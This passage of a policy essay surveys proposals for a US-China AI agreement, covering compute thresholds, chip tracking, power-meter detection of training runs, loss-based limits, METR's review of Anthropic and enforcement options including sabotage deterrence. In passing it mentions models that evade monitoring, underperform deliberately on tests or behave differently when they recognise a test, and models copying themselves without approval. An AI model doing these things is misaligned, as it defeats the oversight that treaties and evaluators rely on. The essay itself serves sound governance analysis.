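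Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times MIRI's upper threshold. They chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous system. They also cite an estimate that developers need about a third as much computing each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP four years from now would achieve what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ today (3⁴ = 81). MIRI would therefore restrict research as well as computing.

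The draft would also move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need at least two years to reach the upper threshold but could reach the lower threshold of 10²² in about a week. The limit on chips is therefore much better at preventing secret large training runs than secret medium-sized ones.

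Other proposals set very different thresholds. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, proposed 10²¹ FLOP and a yearly meeting in Geneva to review the figure. The campaign group PauseAI suggested 10²⁵, 10,000 times higher. The thresholds differ partly because people disagree about which capabilities are dangerous, so better measurement of computing would not eliminate the difference.

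The conditional treaty leaves the choice of a number to the safety institutes. Its main weakness is that nobody yet knows how to show that an advanced model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge this, citing Britain's institute, which says its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A model probably cannot help someone build a weapon if it fails a test of biological knowledge, but it may still be harmless if it passes.

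The drafts differ mainly on what should happen while the evidence is unclear. MIRI's draft would keep its ban in place. The conditional treaty says that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model's risk is acceptable, but it requires a pause only if they determine that the risk is unacceptable. A model that they could not judge either way would fail the first standard without triggering a pause. The proposal also does not specify whether one institute could trigger a pause or several would have to agree. This matters because an institute may have full access only to models built in its own country.

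Under MIRI's draft treaty, the limits would be lifted after safety researchers had a record of success over several years, experts agreed on methods for controlling superintelligence, and governments had strong safeguards against misuse. Because the treaty's council works by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the limits in force after the other judged them unnecessary. A state could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would have to cooperate with measures to stop it from building superintelligence after it left.

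Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up the American lead in AI, risk exposing secrets and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They reply that a race would be more dangerous and could leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence. That reply persuades only those who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without the agreement. A government that doubts this would see large immediate sacrifices and a speculative benefit.

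MIRI also admits that neither Washington nor Beijing is worried enough to accept the plan, so its *Summary* proposes starting with a joint promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, followed by official communication channels, advance notice of large training runs and joint trials of inspection methods. In September 2026 the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents, which resembles one of these steps. There is no public evidence that MIRI influenced them.

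### Lawyers and scientists join in

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Whether they are right depends on what each government thinks it could gain by racing alone. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, a race between them is worth 3, racing alone is worth 7 and holding back alone is worth nothing. A country then does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Inspections could provide that confidence. But if racing alone is worth 12, a country does better to race whatever its rival does, so confidence in the rival's restraint is not enough without penalties. The sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), argues that states can limit the development and release of advanced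 AI in ways that other states and independent auditors can check.

Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, say that warnings from technology companies' own leaders call for urgent legal work. Harold Hongju Koh has already tried one way to make progress when official talks stall. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he and other lawyers wrote statements on how existing international law applies to cyber operations, and more than 100 experts signed each one. The group also plans to address AI, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. Such statements can clarify states' existing duties without anyone having to ratify a treaty, but they cannot create a compute threshold.

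Leading Chinese and Western AI scientists have held Track II talks, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, since October 2023. After a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping to design weapons of mass destruction. Governments have not made these red lines internationally binding.

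The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have also run talks on military AI since 2019. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents reached an understanding on human control of nuclear weapons, a policy the Pentagon had already adopted in 2022. As with Pugwash, the dates alone don't show how much the unofficial experts contributed.

### Would an IAEA for AI work?

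OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence might need an agency like the IAEA, and many researchers have developed the idea. Supporters want an AI agency to copy the IAEA's safety standards, inspections, emergency centre and help for poorer countries. Some would track advanced chips as the IAEA tracks uranium. Scholefield and colleagues also point to the IAEA's safety reviews, in which visiting experts read a plant's procedures and interview staff about whether they take risks seriously. Auditors could review an AI company in the same way without first working out how to test its models.

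Hatz found that most analyses also emphasise the idea's limits. Software spreads and changes faster than nuclear material, and private companies lead its development. Chips give off no radiation to help inspectors find them, and a trained model, which anyone can copy once its developer releases it, has no exact equivalent in the nuclear field. Critics add that the atomic bombings of 1945 made the nuclear danger obvious to everyone, while governments still disagree about the dangers of AI.

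The argument about 1945 is weaker than it looks, because governments agreed that the bomb was dangerous and still rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946. The IAEA did not open until 1957. The critics' point about speed is stronger. The agency was 13 years old when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect and 40 when its Board approved the Additional Protocol. An AI agency that gained its powers that slowly would probably be too late.

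In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, Wasil (2024) points out that enforcement depends on powerful governments whose interests change. Wasil concludes that an agreement should aim to gain time for safety research, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, because it is unrealistic to expect countries to comply forever. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI's Aaron Scher says the precedents show that governments can regulate dangerous technology, but not that it will be easy.

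Much of the dispute arises because people use the same name for several different bodies. An agency that set safety standards and coordinated emergency responses would need few new powers, while one that controlled every large data centre would resemble Baruch's proposed Authority more than the IAEA. Hatz reports that many researchers prefer to combine features of several institutions, and argues that even where nuclear history cannot be copied, its failures show what to avoid.

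### Skills that AI advocates need

Treaty drafting requires people who can spot gaps that a party might exploit, and MIRI's first draft contains several. One article requires two-thirds of the council to approve exceptions to the training ban, but another lets a simple majority approve them. Military action against an AI project must stop when "AIAI" confirms that the threat has ended, but the draft creates no body with that name. The draft also has no clause on entry into force, so under the Vienna Convention's default rule any negotiating state could keep the treaty from taking effect. MIRI's summary of the revised draft does not mention such a clause.

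MIRI acknowledged this weakness, describing its authors as "not well-versed in international law" and offering the text as an example for experts to improve. Specialists in AI policy can also misread older treaties. Wasil writes that the OPCW can remove a member, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids this. An AI treaty that allowed expulsion could let a violator escape inspection. Lawyers with the right experience are now interested in AI, including Koh, who was the US State Department's chief lawyer from 2009 to 2013, according to Just Security's *Harold Hongju Koh*. But there is no public sign that he or similarly experienced lawyers have revised the advocates' drafts.

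Verification engineering is the work of turning a promise into something inspectors can measure. Without it, lawful conduct can look like a violation, as in the dispute over Soviet nuclear tests, where a formula suited to Nevada made permitted explosions seem too large. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a better example. For the INF Treaty, engineers built a detector that used neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from a similar one that was allowed. No comparable instrument can show whether an AI system will cause harm.

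AI groups have shown more technical skill than skill in treaty law. MIRI's definition of FLOP prevents developers from lowering their count by switching to a different number format. Its first draft treaty limited unmonitored groups of chips only by speed. The revision also limited their memory, to make secret training across many small sites harder. These details do not establish whether inspectors could enforce the rules.

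Knowledge of conference procedure helps drafters see who could block a decision. In MIRI's first draft, a majority of a 15-member council could order a challenge inspection. The revised draft leaves that decision to the United States and China, acting by consensus. Read literally, this would let either country veto an inspection of its own data centres. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless there is a vote to stop it.

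The advocates have potential allies with experience of such rules. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argues that the world has governed dangers such as nuclear weapons and infectious diseases before and must now do the same for AI. Ahmet Üzümcü, a Turkish diplomat, ran the OPCW from 2010 to 2018. There is little evidence that the AI groups have experience of negotiating treaties. Some are trying to learn. Wan and colleagues describe a two-day event in April 2026 at which about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students used historical data to work on AI governance.

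Advocates also need to know what each government wants and whether a private hint reflects its policy. Khrushchev's mistaken belief that the United States would accept three inspections shows the danger of getting this wrong. MIRI's first draft gave Britain, France and Russia the same votes as the United States and China, so other countries could have outvoted the two that mattered most. The revision gave each of those two a veto. The scientists' dialogues give some advocates Chinese contacts, but scientists cannot speak for the Communist Party's leaders. There is no good public evidence that any AI group knows which limits those leaders would accept.

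Finally, someone has to win approval for the treaty at home. In 1999 Democratic senators demanded action on the treaty banning all nuclear tests, and the Republican leadership called a vote before the treaty's supporters had enough votes. It needed a two-thirds majority, and the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48. Deep Cuts' *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that ratification was difficult even in arms control's best years, but still recommends binding treaties as the main goal. An American president can sometimes avoid the two-thirds vote. Congress approved the 1972 freeze on missile launchers by a joint resolution, which needed only a simple majority in each house.

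MIRI changed the title of its own proposal from "treaty" to "agreement", which leaves room for such a route, but its published path to adoption doesn't mention the Senate. MIRI says in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* that members of both houses of Congress have asked it for concrete proposals. Those requests show that MIRI has some access in Washington, but there is no public evidence that it or any other AI group has secured the necessary votes.

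## Could breaches of an AI agreement be detected?

Before accepting limits on their own AI companies, American senators or Chinese leaders would want to know whether the other side could break the same limits unnoticed. Most of the drafts limit large training runs, which need thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and weeks or months of work. A finished model is much harder to trace because it is only a set of files.

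Koopmanschap and Barten divide checking compliance with such an agreement into three tasks. Inspectors must follow new chips from the factory to a monitored data centre, find unmonitored chips, and check what the monitored chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight published proposals and found that most of the detail concerns monitored chips, although a state that planned to cheat would have more reason to use unmonitored ones.

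| Task | Main tools | State of the tools in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow new chips | Records from factory to data centre, a register of locations, factory inspections | Companies keep their own records; no international register exists |
| Find hidden capacity | Satellites, electricity data, sales records, informants | In use, but unreliable for smaller sites |
| Check monitored chips | Inspectors and cameras | Familiar from other treaties |
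| | Power meters | Ordinary equipment, but the method for spotting training has worked only in simulations |
| | Network taps, repeated calculations, checks built into chips | Mostly still research |

### Following new chips

New chips should be the easiest to control, because a handful of companies make nearly all the advanced ones. Each chip would get an ID at the factory, and a register would track it through testing, packaging and shipping until its installation in a monitored data centre. Inspectors could then compare the chips in the racks with the register. If the parties could not track a factory's output, they could demand that it stop production, and they could cut off its supply of specialised machines.

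Seven of the eight proposals include a register of chip locations, but only three include inspections of chip factories. Without those inspections, the register would depend on the manufacturers' own counts.

Chips are separate objects, like fuel rods, so inspectors can count them more accurately than they can measure plutonium in a reprocessing plant's tanks. But a register that was 99 per cent accurate would still leave about 200,000 of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips unaccounted for, enough for 20 clusters of 10,000.

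Getting countries to accept the checks may be harder than counting the chips. Taiwan makes most advanced chips, largely for American companies, so China would have to trust Taiwanese and American records. China would also have to let foreign inspectors into its own chip factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, but they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

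### Finding hidden capacity

Epoch AI has tried to find out who owns existing chips and where they are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. The rest are 1.1 million in China and about 3.4 million that belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

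An inspector may know who owns a chip but not where it is. The facilities that Epoch AI has located hold only 15 per cent of the chips, about 3 million. Epoch AI looked only for the largest sites and used public sources such as building permits and satellite pictures, so intelligence agencies probably know of many more sites.

Satellite images can reveal a large data centre by its cooling equipment, even though they don't show the chips inside. About 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw 10 megawatts (MW) and need cooling plants that are unusually large for a building of some 2,000 square metres. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In 2025 Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every one above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones.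 Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat 10 MW as the size below which satellite detection becomes unreliable. They acknowledge that the figure comes from a single study, and an agency with better images might find smaller sites.

Electricity records could help if the local power company cooperates, because a data centre draws a steady load day and night, though smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. At the chemical weapons inspectorate's pace of about 240 industry inspections a year, visiting every site above 10 MW would take between 17 months and five and a half years, and visiting every site above 0.1 MW would take at least 40 years.

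These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might conceal a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A large secret site needs builders, engineers and suppliers, any of whom might talk, and an exile group exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. A smaller site employs fewer people who could reveal it.

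If the parties could track every new chip, they would need to find hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Inspectors faced a similar problem in North Korea in 1992, when they had to work out how much plutonium the country had made before they arrived. Unlike plutonium, chips lose much of their value within a few years, as they break down and newer ones outperform them. But a shrinking stock of old chips could still be dangerous if developers learned to build more capable AI with less computing power.

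### Checking what monitored chips do

Inspectors can always cut the power to a known data centre as a last resort. That would also stop ordinary uses of AI, which few governments would accept, so researchers are looking for ways to let permitted work continue under supervision. Much of the permitted work is inference, which means running a finished model for its users.

Inspectors can repeat some of the work that the operator has declared. The operator saves copies of a model at intervals during training, along with a record of the data. Inspectors choose some intervals at random and redo the calculations on chips they trust. If the records for 5 per cent of the intervals were false, checking 60 intervals would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. This method can expose false records, but not work that the operator never recorded.

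Inspectors could look for unrecorded work by watching the data that enters and leaves a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that taps the network cables and keeps a record both sides can trust, which inspectors could later compare with the operator's account. The gateway is still only a design, and it would give no information about chips at an undeclared site.

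A simpler way to detect training is to meter a data centre's power use. In most large training runs, thousands of chips pause their calculations together about once a second to exchange results, so power use falls and rises each time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could identify this pattern when the operator claimed to be doing only inference.

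Researchers simulated five-minute recordings of data centres' power use, 200 with a large training run and 200 with inference in its place, all with a few small training jobs in the background. The rhythm in a real run's power use drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so they used a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a signal as its frequency changes. It detected at least 96 per cent of the large training runs and raised false alarms on 1 per cent of the recordings without one. A simpler test that looked for a fixed rhythm detected 98 per cent when there was no drift but only 23 per cent when the drift was moderate. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

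A false alarm rate of 1 per cent is too high to justify an accusation, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods and an honest data centre would set off about three alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the readings and aimed for one false alarm per thousand honest operators, however long the inspectors watched. They also simulated operators who knew the method and tried eight ways of disguising their training, most of which failed. The most effective disguise hid 73 per cent of the five-minute readings, but the combined test still caught 87 per cent of those runs within a day. In a small experiment, an operator using this disguise needed 93 per cent more compute to train an equally good model.

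These results are promising, but nobody has repeated them with a meter at a real data centre. The researchers had no measurements to check their simulation of inference against, and they tested the disguise's overhead on a model thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. Other workloads with a regular rhythm could trigger the alarm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Equipment that smooths a site's power use could also hide the rhythm, and a data centre might install it for innocent reasons. Inspectors might therefore have to place their meter closer to the chips.

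The meter shows that training is under way but not how large the run is. This is the biggest limitation for an agreement with a compute threshold, because inspectors would need other evidence to tell a permitted small run from a forbidden large one.

### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Inspectors can estimate the compute in a training run from the number of chips and the time they spend on it:

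compute = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them at 40 per cent use perform about 4 × 10¹⁸. If satellites missed a cluster of this size, inspectors would have roughly 290 days to find it before it exceeded a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about three days if the limit were 10²⁴.

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now would need about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, a thirty-sixth as much.

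| Years from now | Compute for the same capability (FLOP) | Time on 10,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 290 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 290 days | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 48 days | 1,700 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 8 days | 280 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 32 hours | 46 |

If a ban's threshold stayed at 10²⁶, a developer could, after two years, build the system it was meant to prevent with less than 3 per cent of the permitted compute. A lower threshold would remain effective for longer. The compute needed would fall below 10²⁵ in about 15 months and below 10²⁴, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about two and a half years. If efficiency only tripled each year, as in the estimate that MIRI cites, it would take just over four years to fall below 10²⁴.

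The parties could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but then they would have to find much smaller clusters. Within two years, 280 chips would be enough, and they would draw about 0.3 MW, far too little for a satellite to detect. Inspectors would also have to monitor many more companies doing harmless work.

The rate of improvement is uncertain and probably differs between capabilities, but a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP already looks too high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the leading American developer Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, in many cases far less. They included some of the most capable models of the year, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban only runs above 10²⁷, though both would require a licence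 from 10²⁵.

Daley adds that a model can gain abilities without a new training run by using more compute to answer each question. Daley still thinks monitoring training compute is sensible for now, because a large run is visible and produces evidence before the model is finished.

### Measuring the models

An agreement could instead limit how good the models are. One candidate measure is pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text one piece at a time. Its loss is

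loss = −average of ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. If the model gives every correct piece a probability of 25 per cent, its loss is about 1.39. At 50 per cent the loss is 0.69. A lower loss means better predictions, however little compute the developer used, so a limit on loss would catch the gains in efficiency that a compute threshold misses.

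On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published loss figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers adopt common limits, based on loss and other measures, and promise not to cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had been falling by 0.156 a year since early 2026, about seven times as fast as before. Developers would have taken more than two years at the old pace to reach a limit set 0.05 below the best model's loss, but would take less than four months at the new pace.

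Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) relays Kaplan's examples, which use Anthropic's internal score for overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

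Kaplan also warned that developers could make a model's loss look worse without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick at once but might miss a subtler one, so an independent reviewer would have to examine the developer's training code and data.

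Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss, because it would slow development and the parties could improve the rule as they found its faults. They are more concerned about discoveries that developers make but cannot use while the limit lasts. Companies could use these discoveries to advance very quickly if the limit ended, and so could a single company that broke it. A compute threshold has the same weakness unless the agreement also restricts research, as MIRI's draft does.

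Kaplan recommends tracking three things alongside loss: the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Tests of finished models would cover both stages of training, but by the time inspectors can test a model, it already exists and someone may have copied it. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests, or the model might behave differently when it recognised a test. And a government would have to give foreign inspectors access to some of its country's most valuable software.

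### The speed of research inside Anthropic

The share of AI research done by AI might rise before a jump in capability, so tracking that share could give earlier warning. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. The best outside attempt to measure it so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

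METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, equivalent to about two and a half people working full time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic's capability scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration but was very unsure of this.

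In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. If an agreement had required a pause once AI doubled the speed of research, these figures could not have settled whether Anthropic had to stop, and a company could have chosen the description that suited it.

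Access affected the findings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders who had read only the public report would have had little basis for that judgement.

### What inspectors would learn

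METR saw much more than it could publish. Anthropic removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other AI developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company gives METR access similar to an employee's because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Some details are commercially sensitive, and others could help people with bad intentions.

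Anthropic and METR had agreed that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but that METR could disclose the removal and say whether its findings depended on what was missing. This is a sensible rule that an AI treaty could copy, because it would stop an inspected company from concealing that it had withheld information. Readers still had to trust METR's account of the evidence, and METR was unsure how to interpret much of it. Anthropic had also invited METR in. An inspector from a rival government would probably see less, and the inspected country would have less reason to accept the findings.

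Daley argues that these difficulties make one another worse. Daley starts from Coe and Vaynman's point that inspectors learn things they were not sent to find. A government that fears this will restrict what inspectors see, which raises more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can use that doubt to demand closer inspection, and closer inspection makes the first government more afraid of spying.

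AI could speed up the extraction of secrets from monitoring data, because software that detects a forbidden training run can also find other sensitive information in the same data. Power readings detailed enough to show how a run's electricity use rises and falls would probably also show how often a laboratory trains models and how often its equipment fails. A rival could store the readings and study them years later with better software. For this reason, Daley thinks that a technically better monitor can make an agreement harder to reach.

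The history of arms control suggests that governments can sometimes avoid this problem by asking a narrower question. Under New START, for example, inspectors counted warheads under covers that hid their design. This approach is harder with AI, because the same cluster may serve paying customers, intelligence agencies and the military, and checking a compute threshold requires several kinds of data about all of the cluster's work. Daley proposes designing monitoring to separate evidence of compliance from other information, and letting the inspected side check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

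Researchers have several methods for detecting breaches while revealing little about the work being checked. A computing cluster could record a short digital fingerprint of each piece of work as it runs. The fingerprint reveals almost nothing, but if the operator later altered the full record, the two would no longer match. Inspectors would then need to see only a small random sample of the records. They could repeat the sampled calculations on a sealed computer that both sides had examined, which would report only whether the results matched. A power meter could likewise send an alarm without disclosing its readings.

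A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, an operator could use one to prove that a training run stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP without disclosing anything about the model. Chips could also sign reports on their own use, but each government would worry that the other had tampered with the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a network gateway intended to work without a processor that both sides trust.

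Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrowly defined tasks, but not in a whole monitoring system facing a hostile state. These methods also protect secrets only at sites that inspectors already know about, so even a perfect proof about 10,000 declared chips would not show whether another 10,000 were hidden. Governments also cannot use mathematics to decide how much doubt to accept, which was the real disagreement when Kennedy asked for seven inspections and Khrushchev offered three.

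Daley recommends that experts from rival countries start testing the instruments together before their governments commit to positions. They would measure what each instrument can detect, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. Scientists spent two decades doing this for the treaty banning all nuclear tests. An AI group would have to move much faster. If compute needs fell sixfold a year, a compute threshold set at the group's first annual meeting would be 36 times too high by its third.

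## Could breaches of an AI agreement be answered in time?

Many arms treaties send their most serious cases to the UN Security Council, where China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, could each veto action against itself. If inspectors proved that one of them had begun a forbidden training run, the other would have to respond itself, perhaps with its allies. The Council could still act against a smaller state, as it did against North Korea in 2006.

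Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. This incentive works best if a country with advanced AI still gains from trading with countries that lack it, and Finke is not sure that it would.

### Matching the breach or cutting off supplies

The simplest response to a breach is to suspend the agreement and start a training run too. This could be fast, because an honest state may have far more chips than a cheating state can hide. A secret cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. If inspectors found it after 240 days, an honest state with 100,000 of the same chips could do the same computation in 29 days and finish first, if its engineers and data were ready.

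But matching the breach restarts the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. A government that fears losing control of AI would hesitate to match a breach, and a government without this fear might not mind if its rival did. Matching is also only a restorative measure, in Iklé's sense, not a punishment.

Cutting off chips and chipmaking equipment would punish a violator slowly. The country could not replace or add chips, but those already in its data centres could finish a training run of a few months. The United States also already withholds much of this technology from China, so it has less left to threaten, and it could regain that leverage only by selling China more chips in return for compliance. China could respond to an American breach by restricting rare earth exports, but that would also take time to affect American computing.

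### Penalties agreed in advance

Governments could save time by agreeing on penalties before anyone cheats. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if another state steals American AI models or attacks the data centres that run them. An AI agreement could likewise specify penalties for breaches and, like the snapback procedure for Iran, let them begin unless members vote to stop them. Someone would still have to decide whether a breach had occurred. The accused state could block that finding if it had a say, while an accuser deciding alone could punish a rival that had complied.

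Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact between governments that expect each other to cheat. They would agree on early warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in computing. If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would have to slow or pause specified work before reaching it. The two governments could do this without agreeing about censorship or military AI, because neither benefits from losing control of a system that can copy itself. Wagman accepts that verification cannot be perfect and aims to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the better strategy.

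The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Shlomit Wagman, who used to chair its risk group, uses FATF as a model for AI in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026). Expert panels would judge both states and companies. Those that complied would gain access to markets, and the rest would face rising costs. The FACT Coalition, an American group that works on illicit finance, explains that major banks adjust their own risk practices after FATF findings, so the penalties do not depend on a vote for sanctions.

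This would avoid the veto, but FATF reviews each country only about once every six years. Banks can also avoid a small economy much more easily than companies could stop dealing with China or the United States. The warning signs would cause disputes too, since even METR, working inside Anthropic, was unsure how much AI had accelerated the company's research.

### Chips that need permission to run

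Building the response into the chips would be faster. Finke describes proposals in which the parties hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so any of them can halt development by withholding its key. For example, if every chip needed a new code from both governments each week, either government could stop the other's training within a week.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes hardware that could support such a system. A secure processor beside each AI chip would save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it could exchange data with. A protective enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

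They also describe a simpler device that limits the connections between chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to each other and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry a model's answers to its users but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model across many groups. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access and monitoring.

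Shared keys would make a response quick and nearly certain at the sites they covered. They would also let each government switch off computers that the other's banks and hospitals depend on, perhaps during an unrelated dispute. Limiting only the links needed for training would reduce that danger. Armies would still be unlikely to accept a foreign key, and if the agreement exempted their chips, a government could train a forbidden model on them. Finke hopes for such hardware but assumes in the analysis that the parties do not have it.

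### Threats of sabotage

In 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments would threaten each other's AI projects even without a treaty. A country that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons that could defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, and the rivals could not rely on a promise that it would never use them. They would therefore prepare to disable the project, with covert sabotage first and then, if necessary, with cyberattacks or missiles. This threat would deter any country from openly seeking dominance. The three called this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Their main example of a project worth attacking is one that uses a large number of AI systems to do AI research without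 human involvement.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that such projects are vulnerable because the data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, and because most AI companies have poor security.

Critics doubt that sabotage would do more than delay a project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers can restore an earlier saved copy of a model if someone tampers with its training. It estimates that Stuxnet, malware designed to destroy Iranian centrifuges, affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons. The bombing of Iran's enrichment plants did far more damage than Stuxnet, but inspectors then lost track of the uranium, and copies of a trained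 model would be much easier to hide.

An attack could also start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a 2018 American policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might not dare to carry out its threat. If developers protected their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, rivals could attack them only with missiles, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

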